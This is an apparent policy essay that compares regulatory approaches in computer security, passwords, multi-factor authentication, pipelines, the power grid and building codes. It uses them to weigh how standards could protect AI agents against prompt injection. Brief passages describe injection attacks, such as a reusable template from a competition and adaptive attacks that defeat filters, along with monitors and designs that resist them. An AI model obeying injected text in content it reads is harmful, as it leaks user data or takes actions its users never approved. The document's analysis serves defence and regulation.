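The evaluation centre expected vendors to start at C2, move on to B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then build the systems that mattered. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluations at B2 or above.

Lipner mainly blames a lack of customers. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it to a security consultancy. Commercial customers had no use for mandatory access control, and the government did not buy enough computers to change how vendors designed them.

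Vendors also had trouble predicting what would pass. A draft of the criteria named example products for each class, but the final text left them out. The draft listed IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2, but RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not clear leftover data. IBM's engineers thought clearing the data would slow the system too much, although a competitor's product did it and received C2.

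Many disputes between evaluators and vendors were about the wording of terms such as "named objects", which they argued over in an online forum that gathered more than 2,500 entries. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors with unusual designs had particular difficulty. One controlled access in an unfamiliar way and had to write an extra tool that reported users' rights in a form the evaluators could follow. If a standard required a quarantined reader, assessors would have similar discretion over designs such as Iqbal's browser agent, which shows the model one page element at a time.

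The government had more success when it lowered its ambitions. In July 1987 NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*. The policy gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring systems up to C2 if those systems held classified or sensitive information and had users with different access rights. The slogan was "C2 by '92". An agency could make an exception if compliance would be too expensive, technically unsound or disruptive, but it had to explain this in writing, name an alternative and keep working to make the exception unnecessary.

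Vendors completed 24 evaluations across all levels from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998, with a peak of 17 in 1994. This increase gives some support to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' proposal that federal purchasing rules enforce minimum requirements for agents. But C2 consisted of features that vendors could add to existing products, and no such policy required B2 across the government, so we cannot tell from this history whether purchasing rules could have created a market for a new architecture.

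### The Common Criteria and the case for the Orange Book

The classes suited some products much better than others. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, points out in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers. Networks soon made such computers less typical. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post written for the book's thirtieth anniversary, says the preset packages of requirements were well thought out but did not work well elsewhere.

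European countries also had their own criteria, so a vendor might need two evaluations. In 1999 the international Common Criteria replaced both systems. Governments and buyers could now write a separate profile for each type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems, instead of relying on a single ranked set of classes.

This flexibility did not make evaluated products safer. Lipner reports that in the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial software found that evaluated products held up no better than others. Members of the scheme eventually decided that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit. In 2014 the US branch announced that it would stop evaluating operating systems broadly and test only specified features. That abandoned much of the Orange Book's approach, but testing whether a feature works is very different from testing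 whether an attacker can get past it.

The best argument for the Orange Book is that it raised the minimum standard of security. Most major vendors sought C2 evaluations, and individual logins, audit logs and control over who can open a file are now ordinary features. Lipner accepts this but isn't sure that vendors would have left these features out otherwise. He judges the programme negatively overall because he thinks it diverted research into dead ends and produced documents that served only the evaluators. He reviewed the criteria while working for a vendor, Digital Equipment, so he may give particular weight to vendors' frustrations.

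Mandatory access control has also done better since then than his account suggests. Android has enforced it through SELinux since 2014, mainly to stop a compromised app or system service from taking over the rest of the device. Users rarely notice, because the rules are based mainly on what each program needs to do rather than on military secrecy levels. The Orange Book was right about the mechanism but tied it to a policy that few customers wanted. A standard that required data labels for agents could make the same mistake if it also fixed which labels to use and when they should block an action.

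### How password rules spread

The first federal password standard, the National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985), was fairly flexible. It listed ten factors, including composition and lifetime, and set basic criteria for each. Composition meant the set of characters a password could use, and the digits 0 to 9 were enough. Security officers had to record which criteria they chose and why. Agencies could ask for a waiver if the standard would cost them too much.

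Later advice was more specific: a NIST guide from the 1990s, quoted in a post on the Security Basics mailing list, recommended requiring special characters and changing passwords periodically. NIST (2004) then announced SP 800-63, a guideline on electronic authentication that quantified the benefit of composition rules. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues doubt that any other document has influenced password policy as much as SP 800-63.

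SP 800-63 estimated a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker is supposed to need. The first character counts for 4 bits, the next seven for 2 bits each, and the ninth to twentieth for 1.5 bits each. A rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters adds 6 bits. A nine-character password under such a rule therefore scores

> 4 + (7 × 2) + 1.5 + 6 = 25.5 bits.

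The 6-bit bonus treats the password as 2⁶, or 64, times harder to guess, as if people chose at random. Weir and colleagues note that a rule requiring three digits leads many people to add "123" to a weak password. In 2010 they tested the measure on leaked passwords, including a set of more than 32 million, and concluded that it was not a valid guide to how well passwords resist guessing. NIST had admitted in the guideline that it had little data on what people choose under particular rules. In 2017 the guideline's main author, Bill Burr, told The Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of his advice.

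Expiry rules had a more plausible rationale. If cracking a password takes months, changing it every month might replace it before an attacker can crack it. A forced change might also lock out someone who had already stolen the password, but for decades nobody measured whether the rules had either effect.

*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reported the first large test of forced password changes. The University of North Carolina made its staff and students choose a new password every three months, with at least one letter, one digit and one special character. The researchers obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and tried to crack them. They could use 7,752 of the accounts for their main test, which measured how often an attacker who knew an old password could work out a later one.

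Their program made small changes of the kind people make, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". When it ran on the attacker's own computer with no limit on guesses, it found the later password in 41 percent of accounts, in under three seconds on average. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but an attacker could still break into 17 percent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average.

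The sample leaves out accounts whose passwords the team could not crack, which probably raises the first figure. Even if the program had failed on all of those accounts, it would have succeeded on about 31 percent of the full set. Expiry would still have shut an attacker using this program out of most accounts, but that would have helped only if the attacker had not already done the damage.

The two kinds of rule may also undermine each other. The program broke 22 percent of the accounts in the second-weakest fifth by estimated strength, but 40 to 44 percent in the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one strong password are less willing to invent another, though they did not test this explanation.

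### How long the old rules lasted

NIST reversed its password advice in *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017). It said organisations should not require mixtures of characters or periodic changes, and should require a change only if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. In *Changes in Password Best Practices*, Schneier welcomed the reversal and called the old rules "failed attempts to fix the user".

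The current edition, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), changes "should not" to "shall not" for both practices. It remains prescriptive, requiring passwords to have at least 15 characters if they are the only proof of identity, or 8 as part of a multi-factor login, and requiring organisations to reject common or previously leaked ones. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that someone who would have chosen "password" tends to choose "Password1!" under composition rules, and that attackers try this early. This time NIST could cite research on breached passwords.

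NIST reversed its position seven years after the study of expiry, and other rules took longer to change. The fourth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in CSF Tools' *IA-5(1): Password-Based Authentication*, required a mix of character types and a maximum password lifetime. NIST did not replace that revision until 2020, and the new one still lets agencies fill in their own composition rules. The payment-card industry's standard required a password change every 90 days until March 2024. Its current edition allows alternatives to expiry but still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits, a kind of rule that NIST now prohibits.

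Some firms apparently still follow FIPS 112, the 1985 National Bureau of Standards password standard that the government withdrew in February 2005. IdenTrust's undated help page *What is a FIPS112-compliant password?* explains how to comply with it and lists capitals, digits and punctuation among the requirements, although the original standard accepted passwords made only of digits.

Some of this delay comes from the incentives of the people who apply the rules. In *Revisiting Password Rules*, Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2016) observe that firms often choose password rules to satisfy policies and auditors, whether or not the rules make sense. A security manager has reason to keep an outdated rule, since dropping it could mean failing an audit and keeping it only risks annoying staff.

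ETSI's requirement to sanitise inputs to AI systems could follow the same course. A filter is cheap to install and easy for an auditor to confirm, but adaptive attacks have beaten most of the filters researchers tested. If the clause spreads into contracts and insurance forms, a correction by ETSI may take years to reach them.

### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor rules require proof of identity from at least two of three categories: something a person knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A stolen password alone is therefore usually not enough to gain access.

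New York's financial regulator adopted such a rule in 2017 for banks, insurers and other firms it licenses. A 2014 breach at JPMorgan Chase had shown the need for one. Attackers entered through a server that lacked two-factor authentication and took contact details for about 83 million households and small businesses. The rule at first covered people who connected to a firm's internal network from outside. It allows a firm's chief information security officer to approve other controls in writing if they are at least reasonably equivalent.

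Europe's strong customer authentication rule for electronic payments took effect in September 2019, although regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020 to comply. It requires two independent factors, so that breaking one does not compromise the other. For online payments, the login code must also be tied to the exact amount and recipient, and it stops working if either changes. Dongol's proofs support the same choice for agents, since approval of an exact message is much safer than permission to send one message of any kind.

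A bank can skip the second factor for some payments if its fraud rate is low enough. For online card payments, the limits are:

| Maximum payment | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

A bank loses the exemption if its fraud rises. Regulators can apply this rule because banks already count fraudulent payments, whereas a supplier of email assistants may never learn that an injection succeeded.

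Fraud on cards issued in the euro payments area fell from about €1.87 billion in 2019 to €1.53 billion in 2021, the first year in which the rule fully covered online card payments. As a share of spending, it fell from 0.036 to 0.028 percent. The pandemic also changed how people shopped during those years, so the rule may not explain all of the decline. In a 2024 report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. Those payments differ in other ways too, but the rule probably accounts for some of such a large gap.

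The effect of New York's rule is harder to measure. In 2021 the state's regulator reported that weak or missing multi-factor authentication was the gap attackers most often exploited at financial firms. This suggests that requiring multi-factor authentication addressed a real weakness, and that many firms had still not implemented it properly four years after the state adopted the rule.

Neither rule stops criminals who persuade customers to approve payments themselves, a method fraudsters increasingly use. An email assistant that asks its user to approve each message has the same weakness.

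### Codes that attackers can phish

The categories also allow methods of very different strength. A criminal with a fake login page can ask for a code sent by text message and immediately type it into the real site. In a 2019 study by Google and two universities, text-message codes stopped all automated attacks on accounts, 96 percent of bulk phishing and 76 percent of targeted attacks. Physical security keys, which check that they are communicating with the real site, stopped every attack of all three types.

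European regulators decided in 2019 that a text-message code could count as proof of possession. New York's original definition of multi-factor authentication gave a text message as an example of such proof. When New York's regulator amended the rule in 2023, it removed the example and required multi-factor authentication for almost all access to a firm's systems, but it did not ban text messages.

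NIST defines a property, phishing resistance, and requires more of it as the stakes rise. The lowest of its three levels allows a password alone. At the middle level, services must use two factors and offer at least one phishing-resistant option, which federal agencies must require their own staff to use. The highest level requires phishing resistance for everyone, based on a cryptographic key that nobody can export from the device. NIST becomes more prescriptive only where the risk justifies it, and it names a type of mechanism that several vendors sell.

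### Why some of these rules worked better

The Orange Book was based on working prototypes and a mathematical model, roughly what CaMeL and FIDES have now, but there was no evidence that people could do their jobs with the resulting systems. Password rules had even less support. By contrast, banks had issued login tokens and card readers for years before New York and Europe required a second factor, so regulators knew that ordinary customers could use them. Regulators already have some evidence of this kind for agents, before writing a rule. CaMeL failed every *AgentDyn* task, which is a warning much like the Navy's trouble with email.

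The successful rules are also specific enough to inspect without being tied to one product. An inspector can easily see whether a login asks for a second factor. Firms have moved from plastic tokens to phone apps and then to passkeys, which use a cryptographic key stored on a device, and lawmakers did not have to rewrite the requirement each time. A comparable clause for agents might require a control outside the model to approve any consequential action that untrusted content could have influenced. It could let firms choose labels, a fence or some later design, and require stronger guarantees for agents that handle money or medical records. Like the two-factor requirement, it would allow some weak versions at first.

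A promise to revise the text is not enough to correct those weaknesses. The Department of Defense promised regular formal reviews of the Orange Book, but the 1985 edition was the last, and most later changes came through interpretations that vendors found opaque. NIST did revise its password advice, but the old version remained in documents that had copied it. A standards body could reduce the risk of outdated requirements for agents by setting an expiry date for any clause that names a design, and by asking regulators and insurers to cite the current edition instead of copying its text.

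## Regulatory history: pipelines, power grids and industrial control systems

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has applied both kinds of rule to the same pipeline operators. In July 2021 it ordered them to take specific security measures. A year later it let them write their own plans for achieving set outcomes, subject to its approval. Both versions strained the agency's small staff, and no public data show how many attacks either prevented. The rules for the North American power grid have also moved towards specifying outcomes, but when utilities could decide which of their assets were critical, most reported having none.

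### The 2021 pipeline directive

In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the US East Coast for a week. The attackers had broken into its information technology (IT), the computers used for office work. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, although there was no evidence that the attackers had reached its operational technology (OT), the computers that run pumps and valves. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) recounts that the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines had been voluntary until then.

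TSA responded with two directives under an emergency power that requires no public comment. An official told Congress that the second would be "rather prescriptive", according to FCW's *TSA preps second pipeline cyber directive* (2021). TSA kept the text confidential, but CSO, a security magazine, reported that it covered password changes, antivirus protection, Microsoft macros and the small industrial computers that control equipment.

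A redacted copy later became public. Its clause on network segmentation, quoted in Waterfall Security Solutions' *Simplifying Network Segmentation for the TSA Pipeline Security Directive* (2022), required separation "sufficient to ensure" that the OT system could keep running "at necessary capacity" after attackers had compromised the IT system. The clause therefore required an outcome, the ability to keep operating, which Colonial had lacked. Under that requirement it listed specific measures, such as preparing manual controls so that staff could physically disconnect the industrial network. An operator could separate the networks with firewalls or with the one-way gateways that Waterfall sells, which have only a laser on one side and only a light sensor on the other, so no data can travel back.

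Operators objected mainly to measures that seemed to come from office IT. SecurityWeek's *Updated TSA Pipeline Cybersecurity Requirements Offer More Flexibility* reports that one rule required them to reset the passwords on all industrial systems fairly quickly. Passwords are much harder to reset on industrial equipment than on office computers, and critics warned that applying IT practices to such equipment could cause disruptions and safety problems. The Record quoted Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, as saying that TSA "has screwed this up".

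The directive let operators ask TSA to approve alternatives to any specific measure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity*. In one case, TSA let a large operator add a layer of access control across more than 750 sites without changing any of its 5,000 or more industrial devices. But operators submitted 380 requests, and TSA had processed only 41 by July 2022, according to Nextgov's *TSA Implements 'Surge Team' to Allow Pipeline Industry Flexibility on Security Directives* (2022). The agency had to set up a team of security experts, policy writers and lawyers to deal with the rest.

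TSA's answers to senators in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Mr. David P. Pekoske* (2022) help explain the backlog. The agency had 51 people supporting pipeline cybersecurity that month, up from six in 2018, but only 19 were specialists dedicated to it. That was 20 requests per specialist, each about equipment the operator knew far better than TSA did.

TSA's records did not show the feared disruptions. Nextgov reports that fewer than ten operators' notices warned of a possible disruption, and that the federal pipeline safety regulator found no real risk in any of them. The operators may still have been right, because an operator that feared a particular measure could request an alternative instead of carrying it out.

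### From measures to approved plans

TSA first added some flexibility in a revision that a federal oversight board ratified in January 2022. In July 2022, TSA issued a new version, 02C, which its parent department, DHS, described as "more performance-based and less prescriptive". Operators now had to achieve outcomes in network segmentation, access control, monitoring and patching, and each had to submit a plan describing how it would do so. TSA inspectors check each operator against its approved plan.

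The segmentation clause changed less than these labels suggest. TSA's renewed directive, *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024), requires operators to have measures "designed to prevent operational disruption" to the OT system when attackers compromise the IT system, or vice versa. The 2021 clause required separation sufficient to *ensure* that the pipeline could keep running. Under the later wording, an operator whose well-designed separation fails has arguably still complied. Operators must also document more than before, including every external connection to the industrial network and the defences at each internal boundary.

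The rule on passwords changed much more, from requiring a complete reset to requiring that the plan include "a schedule for memorized secret authenticator resets", which leaves the timing to the operator and TSA. For patching, TSA (2022) asked operators to install updates "in a timely manner using a risk-based methodology". The 2024 text lets operators write that methodology and set their own timetable, but they must prioritize flaws on a government list of those that attackers already exploit. If a patch would severely degrade operations, the operator must describe what it will do instead, and by when.

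TSA calls all this performance-based, but most of it is management-based. The National Academies had warned about confusing the two. Operators do not have to show that a pipeline survived a simulated attack or stayed within some limit on lost hours. They also help define the outcome, because a disruption is an interruption of "business critical functions", and under the 2024 text each operator determines what those are. TSA can overrule an operator that leaves an important system out of its plan. A regulator of email assistants would need a similar power, or a supplier could decide that customers' home addresses were not worth protecting.

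Operators must still take some specific measures, including blocking traffic to and from known malicious addresses, stopping unauthorised macros from running, and encrypting industrial traffic that crosses the office network. The clause on multi-factor authentication accepts other controls that reduce risk to a "commensurate" degree. Because the clause itself allows alternatives, an operator can justify one in its plan without filing a separate request.

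The new version replaced each operator's several requests for exceptions with one plan, but TSA had to judge the whole plan. TSA set itself no deadline for approvals, and the old measures remained binding on each operator until its plan was approved, as an executive quoted by SecurityWeek pointed out. By July 2024, TSA had approved a plan for every operator then designated as critical. This suggests that a regulator can review such plans for about a hundred firms if it hires specialists. It could not review plans from every firm that sells an email assistant, but it might be able to for the few whose agents control payments or industrial equipment.

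Agents also change faster than pipelines. Under the 2024 text, an operator must ask TSA to amend its plan when it makes a change meant to last at least 45 days, and it can file the request up to 50 days after the change takes effect. Letting operators file afterward avoids the delays that FIPS 140 caused for security fixes. But the five Claude models released between June and November 2026 came out 38 days apart on average. Under the same rule, an agent supplier that always used the latest model could argue that none of its changes was meant to last 45 days, and never have its plan reviewed.

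### What auditors found, and the missing permanent rule

The department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the 2021 directives should strengthen operators' defences if implemented. However, several critical operators had failed to meet at least one requirement of the second directive, according to HSToday, a trade publication. TSA could not easily tell the auditors which requirements remained unresolved, because it had no formal system for tracking them. It therefore lost much of the advantage of prescriptive rules, which are supposed to be easy to check.

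In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported a different fault, that TSA's directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, according to ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog*. A ransomware attack had prompted the directives, yet the gap remained after TSA switched from requiring specific measures to requiring outcomes. A regulator that doesn't know which defences matter will probably leave them out of a list of measures, and may also fail to notice when they are missing from a firm's plan.

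The directives were meant to be temporary. TSA told the inspector general that it aimed to publish a permanent rule by September 2024, but it only proposed one that November. The proposed rule would cover 115 pipelines, along with railways, transit agencies and bus companies, and would keep the system of approved plans, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service reported in June 2026 that the rule was still not final and that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulatory burdens could delay it further. TSA has kept renewing the pipeline directive, most recently as versions 02E and then 02F, which took effect in May 2025 according to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025).

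The expiry dates helped somewhat, because each renewal gave TSA a chance to correct the rules. TSA fixed the worst problems in the 2021 directive within a year, while NIST took far longer to reverse its password advice. But operators have been planning around rules that expire every year or so, and TSA didn't have to consult the public before they took effect.

### The power grid's standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. NERC's cybersecurity standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), have been mandatory in the United States since 2008. Around 2010, NERC began to favour "results-based" requirements, which state a level of performance, a risk to reduce or a competence staff must have.

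The clause on malicious software shows the difference. Early editions required antivirus software and similar tools on covered devices wherever technically feasible. A lot of grid equipment cannot run antivirus software, so utilities had to document and submit exceptions. The edition in force from July 2016 requires methods to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code". A utility can now comply without an exception by configuring a device to run only approved programs, which may well be safer than antivirus software.

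The same edition remained specific in other places:

| Subject | What the utility has to do |
|---|---|
| Patches | Review new security patches at least every 35 days, then within another 35 days install them or write a dated plan to reduce the risk |
| Passwords | Use at least eight characters of three types, as far as the device allows, and change them at least every 15 months |
| Remote access | Route users through an intermediate computer, so that their own machines never connect directly to protected equipment |

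The password clause contains both of the practices that NIST now prohibits, while the remote access clause, which specifies an architecture, remains good advice. It works because remote access is easy to define and engineers can do nearly all the same work through an intermediate computer. Of the agent designs, a quarantined reader that sorts issue reports comes closest to meeting both conditions. A quarantined reader that handles a whole inbox fails the second, because the assistant loses much of the information it needs to write a good reply.

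The patching clause shows how a precise rule creates paperwork. A utility has to complete and document more than ten reviews a year, and a late one can be a violation even if no patch is needed. But a utility that writes a plan on time need not install the patch within the 70 days. The clause usefully ensures that somebody considers each patch, but an auditor who finds every form in order learns little about how many known flaws remain open.

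FERC accepted that some requirements did little to protect the grid. In 2012 it invited NERC to identify them, and the following year it approved the removal of 34 across all of NERC's standards, including one that required a warning banner on login screens. Not all violations are trivial, though. In 2019 NERC reported a $10 million penalty for 127 cybersecurity violations, of which it classed 52 as minimal risks, 62 as moderate and 13 as serious. That case was unusually bad, so the proportions do not describe utilities in general.

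NERC had more trouble when it tried to give utilities discretion. It worded 17 requirements so that utilities had to carry them out in a way that "identifies, assesses, and corrects" deficiencies, hoping that auditors would stop penalising every small lapse. FERC objected in 2013 that the phrase was too vague to enforce consistently, and NERC removed it. ETSI's requirement that AI systems be designed to "withstand" attacks is open to the same objection.

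The early standards also let each utility choose its own method for deciding which assets were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to those. In April 2009, NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, wrote to the industry that only 31 percent of the separate companies responding to a survey had reported any critical asset, and only 23 percent a critical computer system. He found the figures worrying enough to ask companies to look again, though some small utilities may have had none. NERC later replaced the utilities' own methods with fixed criteria, such as a capacity of 1,500 megawatts at a single power plant.

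This is a warning about proposals to require deterministic controls only for an agent's "high-consequence" actions, as Perplexity suggested to NIST. If suppliers decide which actions those are, many will conclude that their products have few or none. The standard should list at least the obvious high-consequence actions, including payments, messages to outsiders, deletion of records and changes to permissions. Suppliers would then have to control those actions but could choose how.

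### Why there is so little evidence on attacks

Nobody can say how many attacks the pipeline directives or the grid standards have prevented. Both regulators count violations instead, because violations leave records. Through 2024, no cyberattack was publicly known to have cut off electricity to customers in North America, either before or after the grid standards became mandatory. Comparing North America with Ukraine, where attacks caused blackouts in 2015 and 2016, doesn't isolate the effect of the standards, because Ukraine faced a hostile neighbour willing to cause blackouts. For pipelines, the change from measures to plans applied to all covered operators at nearly the same time, so there was no comparison group.

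Regulators of agents should be able to get much better evidence than TSA had in 2021 or 2022. An operator can't let strangers attack a working pipeline thousands of times to see what breaks, but testers can do that to a copy of an email assistant at little cost. Before deciding which kind of clause to write, a standards body could test two groups of products, one built to a named design and one whose suppliers chose their own defences. Such tests would still have all the limits described earlier.

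### Security levels in IEC 62443

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, connects required functions to the attacker they are meant to stop. The owner divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and chooses a target level from 1 to 4 for each. The standard then lists the functions that a system needs at that level. Its requirements for network segmentation build up like this:

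| Level | Attacker | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm casually or by accident | Logical separation of the control network from other networks |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills | Physical separation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | A control network that can run without any connection to other networks |
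| 4 | A similar attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation | Isolation of the most critical control networks from the rest |

Level 3 is close to what TSA's 2021 segmentation clause required. IEC 62443 prescribes functions but leaves open how to build them, and does not specify a brand of firewall or a network layout. It also allows compensating measures where a system cannot provide a function itself.

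A zone can have different targets for different kinds of protection. The standard has seven categories: authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability. If Tᵢ is the target in category i and Aᵢ is the level the installed system achieves, the zone meets its target when

> Aᵢ ≥ Tᵢ for every i from 1 to 7.

Setting a separate level for each security requirement would suit agents well. An email assistant might need level 3 for confidentiality and data flow but only level 1 for availability, because its user can answer email by hand for a day. An agent that runs a factory might need the reverse. A single attack success rate or certificate would not show these differences.

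The levels are less exact than the notation suggests. A committee of experts assigned physical separation to level 2 and independent operation to level 3 by judgment, not from tests in which attackers with "moderate resources" failed. Assessors mostly check that the functions are present and work properly. Certification can include tests for vulnerabilities, but these do not measure how much effort an attack would take. A level 3 rating therefore describes a system's design, although the level is defined in terms of an attacker.

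Grading products by the skill of the attackers they can resist would be less reliable for agents than for industrial control systems. In a factory, a skilled attacker usually has to study the particular equipment, and what they learn is hard to reuse elsewhere. A prompt injection is text that anyone can copy. For example, the control-panel template in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe needed only small changes to work on other models. Once someone posts such a template online, an attacker with no skill can defeat a product previously rated secure against experts. AI systems that write new injections further weaken the link between an attacker's skill and the danger they pose.

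A standard for agents could instead set levels by what an attacker can see and reach, which does not change when someone publishes a better injection. At the lowest level, the attacker could send the agent content but not see anything the agent sends out. At the next, the attacker would also receive the agent's messages, as anyone who emails an assistant does. Higher levels would cover an attacker who can time those messages, notice refused requests, or plant text in the agent's long-term memory. Dongol's proofs already distinguish several of these cases, and some of his agents are secure in one and leak in another. A supplier would have to show that its product is secure at the level that matches how customers use it, and an assessor could check that match without predicting how skilled future attackers will be.

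## Studies comparing types of rule, and rules that combine them

Regulatory theory on choosing between types of rule gives little support to requiring one design or one test result for all agents, because products differ, change quickly and are hard to measure. It favours management-based rules, and current standards mostly contain rules of this type. But a regulator can use different types of rule for different harms, and some harms from agents are much easier to rule out than injection in general. A rule can also name a default design and let firms depart from it, though such rules have worked badly when officials had to accept a faulty default or when nobody kept it up to date.

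### Three questions for a regulator

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice between types of rule depends on whether the regulator can measure results cheaply and whether firms resemble one another. These conditions matter because regulators have to spend money on research, monitoring and enforcement. If all three were free, any type of rule would work, because the government could write an infinitely detailed design rule and revise it whenever technology changed.

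| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or outcome-based | Outcome-based |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Prescriptive | Management-based |

The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, another chapter of their 2018 study, adds that the choice of rule depends partly on whether anyone understands the cause of the harm. Steel pipelines corrode from the outside, and engineers know that a low-voltage current prevents this in a wide range of conditions, so US and Canadian regulators require the current. To prevent pipes from bursting, the US regulator gives a formula for the highest safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and wall thickness. To prevent damage from digging, the regulator requires a telephone service that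 diggers can call first, plus a prevention programme that each operator writes for itself, because a pipe under a farm faces different dangers from one near houses.

The security of agents is only partly measurable. Attack tests can show that an agent is insecure, but passing them is little evidence that it will resist attacks unlike those the testers tried, and a customer may never notice a leak. However, Coglianese and Lazer also count a result as measurable if the regulator can predict it accurately from something else, as carbon dioxide emissions can be predicted from the inputs a plant uses. The closest equivalent for agents is software that controls a tool. If a monitor lets an assistant send mail only to listed addresses, an inspector can predict that no injection will make it send mail anywhere else. This works much better for a message's destination than for its content.

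Agents vary, and researchers' preferred designs changed several times between 2023 and 2026. Some narrow groups of agents, such as tools that sort issue reports, are more uniform.

A regulator needs to understand the remedy for a harm as well as its cause. Researchers know why a model obeys instructions in untrusted text, and which combinations of data and tools make that dangerous. But they don't have a trusted remedy that suits nearly every product, comparable to the electric current that protects pipelines from corrosion.

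Agents in general therefore belong in the bottom right of the table, and ETSI's emphasis on threat modelling and risk management fits the theory. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that management-based rules work only if the regulator can get firms to plan for the public's benefit and then carry out their plans. One of their examples, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, requires firms to write plans for using less of them but does not require them to follow the plans. The National Academies cite research suggesting that planning turns into paperwork at some firms once they have fixed the easier problems, and a supplier of email assistants could similarly file nearly the same threat model every year.

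The size of the regulator's staff also matters. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they coped by using checklists, often visiting several facilities in a day. Britain and Norway, which review each operator's safety plan, needed relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. Small firms may also prefer to be told what to do. When the US pipeline regulator extended its management rules to local gas companies, many of the smaller ones complained that they lacked the engineers to design their own programmes. The trade associations that asked NIST for flexibility may not represent the views of a three-person firm that sells an email assistant.

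All this is more theory than evidence. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* concludes that claims about the merits of each type of rule are too often anecdotal, and that systematic research comparing the types is lacking. The two best-known failures of outcome-based rules show how such rules can go wrong, but not how often, because people rarely write case studies of rules that worked.

### New Zealand's leaking buildings

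In January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. Builders could use any method that met the code, and a council or private certifier had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it did.

Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes what followed. From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular. They had no eaves, and builders often fixed the outer cladding to the timber frame without leaving a gap for drainage. After 1995, much of the timber was untreated. Wind drove rain through cracks in the cladding, the water had no way out, and the frames rotted.

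The consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had the problem. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repairs and related costs. Other experts have put the cost at NZ$23 billion, according to *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025).

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, observe that many people see the episode as a textbook example of how not to write outcome-based rules. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), however, in the official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, called the law fundamentally sound and found that most interviewees did not want the old rules back. They put much of the blame on how officials applied the law. Unlike most of the code, the provisions on durability and moisture gave officials nothing definite to measure,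 so being "satisfied" was a matter of opinion. Councils and certifiers often relied on product appraisals and industry statements without checking them further.

The political scientist Peter May concluded in 2003 that the problems "would still have arisen" under the old rules (quoted in Layton), though officials would very likely have dealt with them before they became a crisis. He pointed out that British Columbia and parts of the United States had similar moisture problems under quite different rules. If he is right, the type of rule mainly affected how long the problem went unnoticed.

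Layton also argues that NZ$11.3 billion greatly overstates the cost of the reform. Layton converts the figure to 1991 prices, discounts it because the repairs stretch over decades, and leaves out homes built in the first three years, on the assumption that the old rules would have needed that long to catch the problem. After some smaller adjustments, about NZ$1.43 billion remains. New Zealanders put up NZ$77.44 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so the reform broke even if it made building more productive by

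> 1.43 / 77.44 ≈ 1.8 percent.

This excludes the owners' illness and stress, and nobody has measured the gain in productivity. But it is a fair reason not to judge a flexible rule only by its worst failure.

ETSI's duty to "withstand" attacks resembles the New Zealand moisture clause. It has no pass mark, so an assessor deciding whether an email assistant complies may well rely on the supplier's own test report. Leaked data can also go unnoticed for as long as water inside a wall. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* attributes part of the leaky-building crisis to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. A regulator of agents could avoid this problem by collecting reports centrally. The US offshore regulator set up a system for reporting near misses, and for agents the equivalent of a near miss would be a tool call that a monitor refuses. If many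 customers' monitors began to block the same strange request, the regulator would learn of a new attack before it had succeeded often.

An outcome-based rule that relies on liability also needs someone who can pay. Some New Zealand developers liquidated their companies as soon as they finished a project, which left councils to cover much of the cost. A small agent supplier could close just as easily, so such a rule should probably require insurance.

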